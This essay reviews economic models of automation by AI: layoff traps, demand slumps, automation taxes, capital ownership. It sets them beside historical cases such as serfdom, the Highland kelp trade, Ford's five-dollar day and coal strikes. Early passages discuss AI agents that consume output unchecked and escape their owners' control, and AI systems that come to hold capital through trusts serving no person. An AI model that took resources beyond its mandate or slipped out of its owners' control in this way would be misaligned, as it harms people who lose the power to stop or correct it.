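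These settings are invented, and Catalini and colleagues don't estimate the leak's real size. They also assume that each unit of unchecked, misaligned labour uses up a whole unit of output, which seems harsh for a program that mostly does its job. The mechanism is still useful because it gives owners a reason to need people, as checkers with enough experience to see what the machines are doing. Owners as a group therefore have a stake in human skill, but a single firm has little reason to train juniors, since it can save their wages now and hope to hire other firms' experts later.

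Whether the leak is a loss depends on whose consumption counts. Catalini and colleagues put a weight between 0 and 1 on the agents' use of resources. The agents count as parasites at 0 and as humanity's successors at 1, where human consumption could fall to zero without necessarily making the total worse. Many readers will feel that a formula that permits this leaves something out, but the weight at least makes the value judgement explicit.

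### A few people or nobody

These models differ a good deal in what they take for granted about property:

| Model | Assumption about property |
|---|---|
| Korinek and Suh | Owners of capital receive everything it adds to output |
| Autor and Kausik | The same, under competition; the theorem leaves open who the owners are |
| Restrepo | The same for compute; people can also withdraw and work in the old way |
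| Trammell and Patel | Titles last for generations unless the state taxes them, and AI advisers are loyal |
| Pinter | Owners keep title and profits but can't enforce how agents use capacity |
| Catalini and colleagues | Capital accumulates after unchecked agents have taken their part of output |

In the first four, full automation could leave a few people in charge, owning machines that obey them. In the last two, people still own the capital on paper, but part of it serves purposes that no person chose. If that part grew to include nearly all capital, nobody would be in charge. The practical test is whether an owner who changes her mind can make the machines stop. Ben can, but the heir to a locked trust can't, even if every machine follows the deed exactly.

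A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* commented beneath the essay that AI systems, not the heirs of today's rich, would end up owning the capital. The commenter argued that fast technological change creates new kinds of assets that outsiders can't price, so someone who holds a bit of everything misses the best ones, and that AIs will have better information. Trammell and Patel supply some evidence for part of this argument. Private firms, which most investors can't buy into, held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today. An AI system wouldn't need the legal right to own things. It could run a company or a trust that pays out to nobody, like the third fund, and grow faster than any owner who has to spend some of the returns on living.

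The state that enforces all these titles could also tax them. Trammell and Patel recommend a steep tax on capital and mention a minimum spending rate, which would directly remove Ben's advantage over Anna. They think redistribution becomes easier in one way, because nobody needs to reward hard work any more. But they conclude that the tax would have to be global, because capital can move abroad. If one of two equally rich countries raises its tax and investors send all new investment to the other, the low-tax country has twice as much capital as the high-tax one after about eight years at a 5% return, or less than a year at 100%.

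It would also need voters whom the state still had to listen to. Trammell and Patel suggest that ordinary people might keep real power without being needed for production, because they could still destroy things and AI may give more of them access to dangerous weapons. In a scathing comment, the co-author replies that engineered diseases kill people, so a state that runs on machines has little to fear from them. If the threat did work, a large free population would be a liability to such a state, which would then have a reason to shrink it.

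## Models of lost purchasing power and firms' incentive to automate

Even if mass job losses would send the economy into decline, it doesn't follow that any one firm would hold back from automating. Many people expect firms to stop short of full automation without any tax or threat, because a company that puts its own customers out of work will have nobody to sell to. Henry Ford, with his five-dollar day, is the popular example of an employer who saw this. The economist Alex Imas's *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* cites the writer Martin Ford, who argued that once machines have taken enough jobs "an economy driven by mass-market production must ultimately go into decline".

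### Ten firms with the same customers

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models a sector of identical firms that each decide once, simultaneously, what share of their workers to replace with AI. All the firms can foresee how the layoffs will affect sales.

Say there are ten firms, each with 100 workers who earn 1,000 euros a week. AI can do a worker's job for 300 euros, so each replacement saves 700. Workers who lose their jobs recover 30% of the lost pay on average, from new jobs or benefits, and all workers spend half their income on what these ten firms sell. Each lost job therefore takes 350 euros a week out of the sector's sales. In symbols, with the wage w set at 1:

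s = w − c = 1 − 0.3 = 0.7

ℓ = λ(1 − η)w = 0.5 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.35

Here s is the saving per job, c is the cost of AI, ℓ is the spending lost per job, λ is the share of income that workers spend in the sector, and η is the share of lost pay that they recover.

Fitting AI into a firm also costs money, and the cost rises as the firm moves on to jobs that are harder to automate. In this example, the cost starts at zero and reaches 1,000 euros a week for the last job (k = 1 in the model's notation).

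The ten firms split the market equally, so a firm that replaces a worker loses only 35 of the 350 euros. It saves 700, loses 35, and keeps going until the next job would cost 665 euros to integrate, at which point it has replaced 66.5% of its staff. If the ten firms decided together, they would count the whole 350 euros and stop at 35%. With N firms, the shares of jobs automated are:

each firm deciding alone: (s − ℓ/N)/k

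all firms deciding jointly: (s − ℓ)/k

Both groups end up worse off when the firms decide separately. The table gives the results for the same firm, with its 100 workers, in markets of different sizes. Workers' income includes whatever displaced workers recover.

| Number of firms | Jobs automated | Gain in each firm's weekly profit | Workers' income, % of original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | €6,125 | 75.5% |
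| 2 | 52.5% | €4,594 | 63% |
| 10 | 66.5% | €1,164 | 53% |
| Very many | 70% | close to zero | 51% |

A monopolist automates only as much as a group of firms would choose jointly, because all of the lost spending comes out of its own sales. Each additional competitor bears part of that loss, so a firm with more competitors has less reason to limit automation.

A firm's best choice is still 66.5% even if it knows exactly what the other nine will do, because their layoffs reduce its sales by the same amount whatever it does itself. If all ten agree to stop at 35% and one breaks the agreement, its weekly profit rises by another 4,961 euros, while the other nine lose 1,103 euros each, or about 9,900 in total.

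Cheaper AI leaves the gap between separate and joint automation unchanged, but more productive AI widens it. If the cost of AI falls to 200 euros, firms automate 76.5% of jobs when they decide separately and would choose 45% jointly, the same gap as before. If AI instead produces more per job than a person does, each firm also hopes to take customers from the others. Suppose AI produces 20% more, and buyers outside the sector's workforce spend an amount equal to the sector's original wage bill on its products. Each firm then automates about 85% of its jobs, while the joint optimum is still 35%. But since all the firms expand together, none of them gains market share. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call this a Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in the same place.

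### Why a tax closes the gap

Most familiar remedies change firms' profits without changing what a firm gains or loses by replacing one more worker. In the model, a universal basic income adds the same amount to sales whether or not a firm automates, so firms still choose 66.5% automation. It can widen the gap if higher profits attract new firms. A profit tax takes the same share of profit whatever a firm chooses, so the most profitable choice stays the same.

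Giving workers shares in their employers reduces automation a little. Even if the workers received all the profits, each firm would still automate 63.6% of its jobs, because the workers would spend only half of that money in the sector, mostly at other firms. Owners would not share profits voluntarily, because a firm that gave its workers 100 euros would get only 5 back in sales.

A tax on each automated job works because it charges the firm for the damage to its rivals. With ten firms, the right amount is 315 euros a week. For each job it automates, the firm then saves 700 euros, pays 315 in tax and loses 35 in sales, so it stops when the next job costs 350 to integrate, which is the joint optimum. If the government returns the revenue to the firms in equal lump sums, their profits are as high as cooperation could have made them. If it spends the revenue on retraining instead, workers could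 recover a larger share of their lost pay, which would reduce the tax needed later.

Retraining could close the gap on its own if displaced workers recovered all their lost pay. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas doubt that this will happen soon, because workers in past waves of layoffs had large, lasting earnings losses. They also admit that an automation tax would be hard to administer, since the authorities would need to know which jobs each firm had automated and firms might move the work abroad.

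The tax is set to maximise profits, though. At 35% automation, a third of the workers have still lost their jobs and total worker income is down by a quarter. A government that cared about the workers for their own sake would set a higher tax, and could justify a ban if it cared enough.

### Money that leaves the model

The size of the gap depends on some strong assumptions about spending. In the basic version, the owners spend none of their profits in the sector. Chip makers, electricians and data-centre builders presumably receive much of the 300 euros a week that a firm pays for AI, and much of what it pays for integration, and spend some of that money. The model leaves this out because it holds spending from outside the sector fixed.

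Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax the assumption about owners' spending and find that the gap shrinks but doesn't close. If owners spent half of their profits in the sector, each firm would automate 63.6% of its jobs instead of 66.5%. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also let wages fall as layoffs mount, which reduces the incentive to replace people. This could end over-automation, but only by pushing wages down towards the price of AI, 300 euros a week. Over-automation also persists when firms can enter or leave the market.

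Falling prices are a more serious complication. In the basic version, firms produce just as much after automating as before and sell all of it, at whatever price the reduced spending supports. If outside buyers spend as much as the original wage bill, prices fall by 15.5% when the ten firms automate 66.5% of jobs. Those buyers get the same goods for less money. Lower prices also offset part of the workers' loss, at least for the half of their income that they spend in the sector. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas concede that money totals understate consumers' gains when AI is more productive, but the basic version has the same problem. Their claim that over-automation is pure waste, harming workers and owners alike, leaves out the buyers who benefit from lower prices.

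Assuming a single sector has the opposite effect. A shoe monopolist would lose few sales when its former workers spent less, because they spend perhaps one euro in a hundred on shoes. A λ of 0.5 is more plausible for a large part of the consumer economy, but that has thousands of firms and no monopolist. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that using a single sector understates the damage, because layoffs in one industry reduce sales in all the others.

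The assumption that firms decide only once matters less than it may seem. Players who meet repeatedly can sometimes keep a bargain by threatening to punish cheats, but that is harder here because a firm can't easily see how much of its rivals' work AI is doing, and a rival that has sacked its staff and bought the systems can't cheaply go back.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite the payments company Block as evidence that firms are already behaving this way. Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026 and gave AI as a reason. That fits the model, but it would also fit ordinary cost-cutting. A better test would be whether profits fall across an industry as its firms cut costs by laying people off. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that displacement hasn't reached the scale needed to cause such a fall, and they describe the trap as a vulnerability rather than a crisis under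 way.

### A slump across the whole economy

Gries and Naudé (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, Jobs, Inequality and Productivity*, model a loss of wages that spreads beyond one sector. They add a limit on demand to a standard model of long-run growth. The model assumes that only wage earners consume, not the people who own financial assets or supply the AI, and that investment depends on how many new products find buyers. Better AI raises what the economy can produce, but if it easily replaces workers, it also lowers their share of income. Firms then sell a smaller part of what they could make, and fewer new products succeed.

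Whether growth speeds up depends on which of these effects is larger. In most cases output still grows faster than before, though not as fast as the technology would allow. If AI and people are almost perfect substitutes, which is close to what full automation means, the loss of demand can outweigh the gain and output may shrink. This can happen even though each firm correctly predicts its weak sales and plans for them.

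This result depends heavily on the assumptions that owners never buy anything and that their savings don't lead to investment. Gries and Naudé wanted to explain why wages and productivity had been growing slowly in rich countries, but AI was a weak explanation in 2018, when few firms used it. They noted themselves that AI was spreading slowly, so other causes must explain most of the slowdown.

In *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, Fornaro and Wolf (2026) allow owners to consume and invest. Workers spend all their pay, while owners value wealth for its own sake and save a larger share of each extra euro as they get richer. In their main example, capital's share of income rises from 40% to 43% and the economy can produce 10% more. The outcome depends on the central bank. The table gives the long-run results, with initial output set at 100.

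| | Before | After, interest rate held fixed | After, full employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 93 | 110 |
| Workers' income | 60 | 53 | 62.7 |
| Owners' income | 40 | 40 | 47.3 |

If the central bank keeps the inflation-adjusted interest rate where it was, workers spend less, firms expect weaker sales, and investment doesn't rise to replace the lost spending. Output falls by 7%, even though the economy could produce more than before. Owners' income stays at 40 because, as in Kalecki's profit equation, it depends on what owners consume and invest, and neither has changed.

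Fornaro and Wolf call this a paradox of productivity, since firms automate to raise their profits but get none of the extra profit they expected. Owners as a group don't lose anything either, so workers bear the whole slump. If capital's share rose to 80%, the same formula would give output of 50, with workers receiving 10 and owners still receiving 40. This example goes far beyond the small changes the model was built for, but it illustrates that a deep slump need not hurt owners enough for them to want to prevent it.

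A central bank can do much better by setting interest rates to keep everyone employed. Investment then rises first, while workers' consumption falls for a while before rising above its old level. The bank may face two difficulties. Full employment requires lower real wages at first, and since employers rarely cut pay in money terms, prices have to rise. After the investment boom, consumer spending may be so weak that full employment requires an interest rate below zero, which the bank can't set.

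Fornaro and Wolf therefore recommend an employment subsidy funded by owners. The subsidy makes workers cheaper for firms and gives more income to people who will spend it. Fornaro and Wolf present the slump as a possibility, not a forecast. The subsidy depends on people having jobs, so under full automation it would reach nobody.

### When the young cannot save

*Robots Are Us*, a 2015 working paper by Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, concludes that under the right conditions, workers replaced by smart machines can be left unable to buy what the machines produce. According to the paper's summary, the machines can "undermine their customer base". The mechanism is close to the opposite of the one in the slump models, although the arguments sound the same.

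In their model, each generation works when young and lives on its savings when old. Some young people write code, and the rest provide services that machines can't, called prayers in the model. When code starts to last longer, demand for coders rises, wages go up and the economy booms. But old code accumulates. A chess program that beats every human player doesn't need replacing, so today's coders compete with code written by people who have retired or died. Coders then move into services, and wages fall there too.

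The young then have less to save, and their savings pay for the next generation's buildings and equipment. Kotlikoff, in *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, stresses that the older generations, who did well from the boom, spend what they have before they die. Many growth models treat a family as if it lived for ever and cared about its descendants, so the winners leave their gains to the losers. Kotlikoff finds little sign of such generosity in rich countries. (He also reports that journals kept rejecting the paper as too conjectural.)

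In one simulation that Imas summarises, an improvement in code first raises national income by 7.8%, but income later falls to 4.2% below where it started. Wages end up 25% lower and the physical capital stock 65% lower. The simulation assumes a low saving rate. With a much higher rate, the same improvement makes people permanently better off.

Benzell and colleagues worry about too little saving, rather than the excess saving that concerns Fornaro and Wolf. The firms in *Robots Are Us* can easily sell what they make, but they have less equipment to make it with. Giving money to people who will spend it at once would help in a slump but would not relieve a shortage of capital. Benzell and colleagues favour carefully targeted redistribution between generations and skill groups, and warn that blunt measures such as forcing firms to publish their code can make matters worse.

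The damage also does not necessarily grow with the amount of automation. In *Robots*, a related paper, Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015) find that in some versions small improvements in robots leave later generations worse off, while large ones leave them better off. A fully automated economy might also need little saving from young workers, because owners who reinvest nearly everything, such as Ben in the earlier example, would supply it.

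### When could output shrink?

Imas asks when advanced AI would shrink an economy. He starts with an island where 100 workers catch fish and pick coconuts for 10 owners. Each owner eats 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day and wants no more. Once machines do both jobs, the workers have no income and the owners still want only 200 items a day in total, so machines that could produce 10,000 are mostly idle.

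The island economy shrinks because the owners want only a limited amount and have no reason to build anything else. Imas quantifies this in a simple model of spending. At first, workers receive 60% of income and spend 90 cents of each extra euro, while owners spend 20 cents. Households also spend 38 regardless of income, and total output is initially 100.

AI then cuts labour's share to 5% and prices by 30%. Cheaper goods raise basic spending only from 38 to 40, because people already have most of what they want. Output falls to about 52 because the average household now spends 23.5 cents of each extra euro instead of 62.

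With Imas's own numbers, a small fall in labour's share is enough to shrink output, though he thinks such a collapse is unlikely, partly because the share would have to fall a very long way. If basic spending rises only to 40, output shrinks as soon as labour's share drops below about 57%, a fall of three percentage points. The model is so sensitive because it leaves out everything that could replace wages. Even with labour's share at 5%, output would stay at 100 if basic spending doubled to 76.5, or if owners spent 58 cents of each extra euro instead of 20.

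His other reasons for doubt are stronger. Wealthy people keep finding new things to buy, and AI might offer them life-extending medicine or other goods that nobody sells yet. They can also invest what they don't consume. In principle, interest rates fall until firms want to borrow all that people want to save. Imas extends his model to include investment and finds that a slump then happens only if there is a limit on how far interest rates can fall. The investment needed is still more than half of output, compared with 15% before. With too few profitable projects, output in this version drops to about 37.

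Whether owners would plausibly invest half of all output depends on what they want. Owners who want only consumer goods, and already have enough of them, have no reason to build more machines. Owners who want more computing power, or who simply like to own more, could keep investing for as long as machines can build machines. Growth models in which owners reinvest nearly everything assume this second kind of owner, and in those models the lack of wages doesn't reduce output. Demand is most likely to fall short partway to full automation, when wages have been cut but owners can't yet find enough to build.

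Ownership also matters when demand is not a problem. Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, models an economy where prices adjust and all output is used. Automation still reduces consumption and capital when it makes old equipment obsolete, pushes people into low-skilled work and its profits go to a few owners. It raises consumption and capital when productivity gains are larger and ownership is broader. Bayraktar places the current American economy near the boundary between the two cases, but he chose several important settings to create contrasting scenarios, so the placement is rough at best.

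To keep spending up, Imas would give everyone a stake in capital through a public investment fund that pays dividends, as Alaska's Permanent Fund does. He would ban selling the stakes, because someone who sold theirs and couldn't earn a wage would have nothing left. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas would object that such payments don't slow automation, but automation doesn't have to slow if the problem is that people can't afford to buy things.

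### Who would hold back?

A single firm has almost no reason to preserve its customers' jobs. In the ten-firm example, it automates 66.5% of its jobs instead of the 70% it would choose if it ignored the lost spending. With thousands of firms, the difference disappears.

In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, owners acting together would bear the whole loss of sales, but this would deter them from automating only while AI was expensive or hard to integrate. If AI cost 800 euros a week, each replacement would save 200 euros and lose the sector 350 in sales, so the ten firms would jointly choose not to automate. If AI cost almost nothing and the hardest job cost 500 euros to integrate, each replacement would save 1,000 euros and lose the sector 350. The remaining 650 would cover the integration of every job, so the firms would replace everyone, as would a monopolist. The 315-euro tax wouldn't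 change this, because it only makes firms do what they would have chosen jointly.

Even where joint restraint would raise profits, owners would need a way to enforce it, because competing firms can't rely on each other's promises and competition law would normally forbid an agreement to limit automation. That leaves governments, which can tax automated jobs, lower interest rates or hand out money. They may do so for reasons other than the welfare of the people who lost their wages. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, the central bank at first reaches full employment through investment, while workers consume less. Under full automation, government purchases of the kind Kalecki described could keep up owners' sales, and former workers would get an income only if the government chose to pay them one.

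## Historical cases in which the need for workers rose, fell or was removed

Models of automation usually leave out laws, threats and workers' ability to run away. Real landlords and employers had to deal with all three, and some saw their need for workers rise or fall sharply within a lifetime. Some treated workers worse when labor was scarce, which is the opposite of what we would expect if needing workers restrained employers.

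### Serfdom after the Black Death

The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's people in 1347–51, and surviving English workers could ask for higher pay. In 1349, and again in the Statute of Labourers of 1351, the government ordered them to accept the old wages, but wages rose anyway. Serfdom had largely disappeared from England by about 1500. In much of Europe east of the Elbe, lords instead took away peasants' right to leave between the fifteenth and seventeenth centuries and made them work on the lords' own fields.

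In *The Causes of Slavery* (1969), the economist Evsey Domar argued that scarce labour itself gave lords a motive for serfdom. He starts from a country where land is free. If a family there can grow ten sacks of grain on its own plot, a lord who wants it to work for him must let it keep at least ten. Since the family grows about ten on his land too, he gets nothing. If the law forbids the family to leave, he can let it keep five sacks to live on and take the other five. Domar concluded that free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work can never all exist together, though any two of them can.

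His main example was Russia, where peasants were free before 1550 and serfs a century later. Moscow was at war with Poland-Lithuania or Sweden for 50 of the 103 years from 1492. It couldn't pay for its army from taxes, so it gave its fighting men land, which was useless to them without peasants. But peasants were leaving for the better soil of the Volga, which Moscow began to conquer in 1552. Great magnates favoured free movement because they were luring other peasants away with privileges and protection. The smaller landholders couldn't match these offers and pressed the government to stop peasants moving. Competition between employers protected the peasants until the magnates lost power and the state ended it by law.

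Domar admitted that England after the plague did not fit his theory. Labour was just as scarce there, yet serfdom didn't come back. He considered sheep farming as an explanation, since it needs a lot of land and few people, but found no sign that it had expanded in the following century. He fell back on politics, arguing that landowners did not unite to demand serfdom because those who had lost most of their peasants wanted other landowners' peasants to be free to move, while those who had lost few did not.

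Other historians thought that labour scarcity freed peasants. Naked Capitalism's *Labour Scarcity and Labour Coercion* (2018) contrasts Domar with Michael Postan, Douglass North and Robert Thomas, who stressed that empty farms and town workshops gave peasants somewhere to go. The Marxist historian Robert Brenner rejected both views. He argued in 1976 that population decline could not explain opposite outcomes in east and west, because it had happened in both. His *Agrarian class structure and economic development in pre-industrial Europe* emphasises the balance of power between lords and peasants. In his account, western villages had long managed their own common fields and defended their rights, while lords had often founded the eastern villages, where peasants were less organised. Heide Wunder objected that villages east of the Elbe had communal institutions too.

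The economic historians Alexander Klein and Sheilagh Ogilvie tested Domar's idea by comparing more than 11,000 Bohemian villages as they were in 1757. Lords extracted more forced labour where land was plentiful relative to people. This finding supports Domar, but only for a place where peasants already lacked the right to leave, so it can't explain why Bohemia had serfs and England didn't.

When workers were scarce, peasants could demand more for their labor, but lords also had more to gain by preventing them from leaving. The result depended on whether lords could do so, and the need for workers alone was therefore a poor predictor of how lords would treat peasants.

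Domar also argued that plentiful labour can lead owners to free their serfs. Suppose a free man produces 12 sacks and costs 8 in wages, while a serf produces 9 and costs 4 to keep. The owner clears 4 from the free man and 5 from the serf, so he keeps serfs even though free men produce more. If population growth pushes the free man's wage down to 5 and he still produces three sacks more than a serf, the owner does better to free his serfs. In Domar's words, "they become free provided they stay poor". Full automation would remove this motive for coercion, because owners would have machines to do all the work.

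### Kelp and emigration in the Scottish Highlands

Landlords on the west coast of Scotland needed their tenants badly for about forty years and then hardly at all. Kelp, the ash of burnt seaweed, supplied alkali to makers of soap and glass. Tenants cut the seaweed at low tide, dried it and burned it on the beach. War and import duties kept out barilla, a rival product from Spain, and the price soared. Warde, in *Tiree*, a history of one Hebridean island, gives these prices:

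| Year | Price of a ton of kelp |
|---|---|
| About 1750 | £2 |
| About 1800 | £10 |
| 1810 | £20 |
| 1823 | Just above £9 |
| 1828 | £3 13s |

By 1815 kelp making employed 25,000 to 30,000 people in the western Highlands and islands, according to the historian Tom Devine (1987). Kelpers earned about £2 a ton even when a ton sold for £20 and the landlord's total costs, including shipping, were under £4 a ton. Landlords could pay so little because they owned the seaweed and the land their workers lived on. They divided the old shared farms into small individual holdings called crofts. In 1799 Lord MacDonald's surveyor recommended putting crofts on Skye on the least profitable land, where a family could not live by farming alone. Landlords also set rents higher than the harvest could cover, so tenants had to make kelp.

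The Highland tenants' one strong threat was to leave. Eric Richards, in *Debating the Highland Clearances* (2007), finds evidence that tenants used it to bargain as early as the eighteenth century. Lord MacDonald planned to raise his Skye rents from £5,550 to £9,690, and by April 1803 about two thirds of his tenants in two parishes were preparing to sail for America. He postponed the changes for a year, and most of them stayed. Within two months Parliament passed the Passenger Vessels Act, which set minimum standards of space and food on emigrant ships. The rules protected passengers from dreadful conditions, but they also raised the fare beyond what most tenants could afford. The Highland Society, which landlords dominated, had lobbied for a law against emigration.

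After the war, the government cut the duty on barilla, and factories in Liverpool began to make soda from salt. Warde quotes a minister on Tiree who recalled that at least half the island's adults had once made kelp in season. No kelp was made there after 1837.

Landlords changed their minds about emigration in the same years. Richards writes that practically all of them opposed it until about 1813 and that the reversal came after 1815. By the 1840s they were offering tenants a choice between eviction and eviction with a passage to Canada or Australia, which contemporaries called "compulsory emigration". Devine estimates that landlords and charities helped about 16,000 people to leave in this way during the potato famine of 1846–56.

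On Harris, a sheep farmer refused to renew his lease in the late 1830s unless the landlord, Lord Dunmore, added the tenants' land at Borve to the farm. Dunmore offered the tenants free passages to Canada, cancelled their arrears and promised a fair price for their cattle. When they refused to go, his agents called in troops.

The collapse of kelp was one of several causes. Sheep farming, which needed few workers, was already emptying inland glens during the kelp boom, though landlords then usually moved people to the coast. Population kept rising, and in the famine years landlords feared the cost of feeding people who could pay no rent. The Earl of Selkirk, who had an interest in the matter because he promoted settlement in Canada, doubted that the great landowners had needed so many tenants. In *On Emigration and the State of the Highlands* he argued that they lost more by letting land cheaply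 to retain many kelpers than they saved on wages. He thought the pressure to keep so many came from middlemen, who took the savings on wages while the landlord bore the cost of low rents. That may have been true of some estates, but the chief of Clanranald earned about £9,500 a year from kelp in 1807–09, far more than from rents.

When landlords needed their tenants, they made it hard for them to leave instead of treating them well, much as Domar would expect. Even so, the tenants lost some security when the need ended, because landlords no longer had a reason to keep them and shipped some to Canada. In 1886, decades after the kelp trade died, Parliament gave crofters security of tenure. Devine attributes the law partly to public sympathy. Many crofters had also just gained the vote, and candidates who supported them had won seats in 1885. The law protected people whose labour was of little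 use to their landlords, but it came too late for those already evicted.

### The machine that kept its spinners

Early nineteenth-century cotton spinners worked the mule, a long frame whose moving carriage drew out and twisted hundreds of threads at once. Pushing the carriage took strength and skill, and a strike by a few spinners could stop a whole mill. During a dispute in the mid-1820s, mill owners near Manchester asked the engineer Richard Roberts for an automatic mule. He patented one in 1825 and an improved version in 1830. In 1835 Andrew Ure, whom Marx later quoted on controlling workers, predicted that "mere overlookers of machines" would replace skilled labour.

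Men minding self-acting mules became overlookers, and for decades they were among the best-paid manual workers in Lancashire. Employers tried to replace them with cheaper workers, but in most mills the men stayed. By the later nineteenth century their unions had negotiated detailed lists of piece rates with employers.

The economic historian William Lazonick explained in a 1979 article why spinners kept their position after the self-acting mule removed the need for a strong man. Somebody still had to mend broken threads and keep the machines running, and assistants called piecers did much of this. The spinner, now called a minder, recruited the piecers, drove them to keep pace and paid them out of his own piece-rate earnings. Employers found this cheaper than hiring foremen. The industry also had many competing firms, so a mill that shut for months to break its minders would lose orders to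 its neighbours. Employers therefore kept the minders because they had a stake in them as supervisors and because the minders could withhold their labour in an expensive strike.

The historian Mary Freifeld later disputed Lazonick's claim that the machine had made the minders' skill unnecessary. She argued that the early self-actors needed constant adjustment as the yarn built up on the spindle, and that men kept the work partly because they knew how to do it. If she is right, Roberts's machine did not remove the employers' need for skill, so it is weaker evidence of what happens when that need disappears. Lazonick's explanation could be true of some decades and Freifeld's of others.

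Piecers lost out in this bargain. They did much of the physical work for about half a minder's pay or less, and many waited years for a minder's job and never got one. Employers had no need to treat them better, because the minders disciplined them.

In 1913, about four fifths of the spindles in British mills were still on mules, while most American mills had switched to ring spinning, a simpler method that employers could staff with women and young people. Bernard Elbaum and Lazonick saw this as one example of how rigid arrangements, set by the end of the nineteenth century, led to Britain's economic decline in the twentieth. *Industrial Relations and Technical Change* (Procter and Toms, 2000) calls this view the institutional perspective. Other economic historians reply that firms chose sensibly, because mules suited the fine yarns that Lancashire sold. Whichever explanation is right, ring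 spinning eventually let employers elsewhere do without mule spinners.

### Ford's five-dollar day

In January 1914 the Ford Motor Company cut its working day from nine hours to eight and roughly doubled basic pay, from $2.34 a day to $5, for workers who qualified. The popular story is that Henry Ford did this so his workers could buy his cars.

Ford could not have recovered the cost of its 1914 raise by selling cars to its own workers. It employed about 14,000 people and sold well over 200,000 cars that year, at about $500 each. If every worker had bought a new car every year, they would have spent $7 million annually, while the company expected the raise to cost about $10 million a year. The purchases would not have covered the raise even if the cars had cost nothing to make. Henry Ford later wrote that well-paid workers make good customers, but that holds only for employers as a group,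 which is Wright's collective action problem.

In a 1987 study, Daniel Raff and Lawrence Summers looked to factory conditions to explain why Ford raised wages in 1914. Work on the new assembly lines was monotonous and fast, and many men soon quit. Turnover was 370% in 1913, so the company had to hire more than 50,000 people to keep about 14,000 jobs filled. After the raise, turnover fell to 54% in 1914 and 16% in 1915. Absenteeism also fell, and output per worker rose. Profits rose from about $27 million in 1913 to about $30 million in 1914 and about $60 million in 1916. Henry Ford called the policy "one of the finest cost cutting moves we ever made".

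Raff and Summers read this as strong evidence for efficiency wages. Thousands of men queued outside the gates for a job. The profit figures are weaker evidence than the turnover figures, because the assembly line was speeding up production in the same months and demand for the Model T was rising fast. We can't tell how much of the increase in profit came from better-paid workers.

Turnover alone probably can't explain the raise. Even at $50 each, which seems high for a job that men learned in days, 50,000 replacements would have cost $2.5 million, a quarter of the cost of the new policy. In a later article, Raff argued that Ford raised pay mainly to prevent labour unrest. Radical union organisers had been active in Detroit in 1913, and a handful of men could stop an assembly line. On this account, Ford paid more because workers might act together, rather than because contented men worked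 better.

Ford attached conditions to the higher pay it introduced in 1914. Investigators from its Sociological Department visited workers at home to check that they were sober, thrifty and properly married. The company's generosity lasted about as long as workers were hard to keep. During the Depression, when the unemployed would take almost any job, it cut its minimum daily wage from $7 to $4 between 1929 and 1932. Its security men beat up union organisers in 1937, and it refused to recognise the union until 1941.

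### Coal, oil and the power to stop an economy

Timothy Mitchell, a political theorist, argues in *Carbon Democracy* (2011) that the fuel an economy runs on affects how much democracy its workers can win. In the late nineteenth century, industrial countries came to depend on coal, which moved from a small number of mines along a few railway lines to docks and power stations. Large numbers of people had to dig, load and haul it. Miners worked underground in small groups that no foreman could watch closely. If miners, railwaymen and dockers stopped work together, a city could lose power within weeks.

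Mitchell reports that between 1881 and 1905 American coal miners struck about three times as often as workers in major industries generally. He thinks coal miners' ability to cut off energy by striking, more than shared ideas or mass meetings, forced governments in Europe and North America to concede votes, pensions and the right to organise.

Oil needed far fewer workers than coal for the same amount of energy. They worked above ground, where managers could see them, and pipelines and pumps replaced much of the work of railwaymen. Because tankers could change course at sea, a strike in one country mattered less if companies could ship from another. Mitchell argues that American planners knew this when they used Marshall Plan aid after 1945 to move western Europe from coal to oil, partly to weaken the miners' unions.

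A strike by British miners in early 1972 forced the Conservative government to give them a large pay rise. When they took action again two years later, the government put industry on a three-day week to save electricity, called an election and lost office. In 1984–85 the miners struck for a year and lost. The government had built up coal stocks beforehand, power stations burned more oil, and many miners in Nottinghamshire kept working. The country still ran largely on coal, but it could manage without the strikers' coal for long enough to outlast them.

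The claim about oil workers has clear exceptions. Strikes by Iranian oil workers in the autumn of 1978 cut production from about six million barrels a day to about one and a half million within weeks, and the Shah fled in January 1979, though democracy did not follow. Mexican oil workers struck in 1937, and the government nationalised the industry the next year. Companies could often replace lost oil with oil from elsewhere, but a state that depended on its own oil could not, which left it exposed to strikes by its oil workers.

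Coal also did not reliably produce democracy. Nazi Germany and apartheid South Africa both depended on coal, and South African mines relied on black migrant workers whom the law barred from settling near their jobs. Norway, with almost no coal industry, had given all adults the vote by 1913. Critics have reasonably argued that Mitchell gives too much credit to the physical properties of fuels. The part of his argument that withstands this criticism is close to Silver's point about docks and railways, and it holds only while no substitute is available. Governments understood this and spent money on oil, stockpiles and alternative suppliers.

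### Technology, skills and the vote

Carles Boix, a political scientist at Princeton, argues in *The Varying Fortunes of Democratic Capitalism* (2023) that how well democracy and capitalism work together depends on which workers new technology makes useful. His account covers the whole period since 1800.

The first factories needed many workers, but almost any individual worker could be replaced, because machines split craftsmen's work into simple steps that women, children and labourers could do. The share of skilled workers in American manufacturing fell from 39% in 1850 to 23% in 1910. In Britain, labour's share of national income fell from about 60% in 1800 to 45% in 1845, and men were shorter in 1850 than in 1760. Boix thinks full democracy was impossible in such conditions because owners feared what a poor majority would vote for. By 1914 only about a fifth of independent states had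 competitive elections and let all men vote.

Electric motors and assembly lines then raised demand for people who could read instructions and look after machinery, and large companies needed clerks and managers. Average American earnings in commerce and industry rose by 69% between 1913 and 1937, and more than tripled between 1937 and 1975. Incomes also became more equal. In England and Wales, the richest tenth's share of income fell from nearly half in 1914 to less than 30% in the late 1960s. Owners had less to fear from voters who were doing well. Public schools and health services also supplied firms with capable workers, so owners benefited from spending that helped nearly everyone.

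Computers reversed the trend by taking over routine work in factories and offices. American labour productivity doubled between 1975 and 2016 while median earnings stayed flat. Trust in politicians fell, and populist parties grew.

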